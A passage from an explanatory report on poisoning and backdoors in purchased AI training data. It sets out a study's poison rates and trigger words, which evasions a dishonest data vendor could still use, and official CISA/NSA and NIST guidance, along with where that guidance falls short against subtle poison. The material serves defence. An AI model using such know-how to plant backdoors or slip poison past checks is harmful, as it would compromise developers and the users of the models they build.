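The biggest obstacle for a buyer is the poison rate. In these tests, between 20% and 50% of the training examples showed the backdoor behaviour. If only 250 of 100,000 examples were poisoned, the strongest changes in the weights would probably reflect the ordinary data, and the study didn't test how quickly performance falls as the poison rate drops. The team also scored the results using target words it knew in advance, whereas a buyer would have to spot "whale" in a list of unfamiliar candidates.

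However, a dishonest data vendor could not use some of the study's evasions, because they require control over how the model is trained or how its weights are stored, and here the developer controls both.

### What official guidance asks of buyers

In *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency recommends joint guidance on securing AI data to defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Under the guidance, organisations should verify third-party data before taking them in, run anomaly detection before training, and filter the data again before each round of fine-tuning. Accepted data should be stored in a signed database that logs every change. If the database fails its certificate check when a training run starts, the developer should stop the run and investigate. This check would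 also help prevent quarantined records from re-entering the data.

Some of NSA's advice, such as anomaly detection, works better against crude poison than subtle poison. NSA also suggests adding clean data so that the model "forgets" a small number of poisoned examples. Developers shouldn't count on this, given the results from Souly and colleagues and from Clarke and colleagues.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) is more cautious in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. It notes that data filtering works best when an attacker controls a fairly large share of the training data and less well against stealthy poison. It calls attacks on a few chosen inputs notoriously hard to defend against, and recommends countering them by combining filtering with access controls and records of where the data came from.

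NIST also has a secure software development profile, *Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues), which it says is meant for buyers of AI systems as well as producers. According to the summary *NIST SP 800-218A*, the profile adds a practice of confirming the integrity of training and fine-tuning data before use, starting with an analysis for signs of poisoning and tampering.

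NSA also advises buyers to consider requiring a formal certificate that a dataset is free from known compromised data. The word "known" makes this a weak promise, since a vendor that has never looked for poison could sign it honestly. More usefully, NSA asks data curators and the makers of large general models to describe their filtering methods and supply test results. A buyer could require the same in its contract, along with the annotator, batch and source-model fields for every record.
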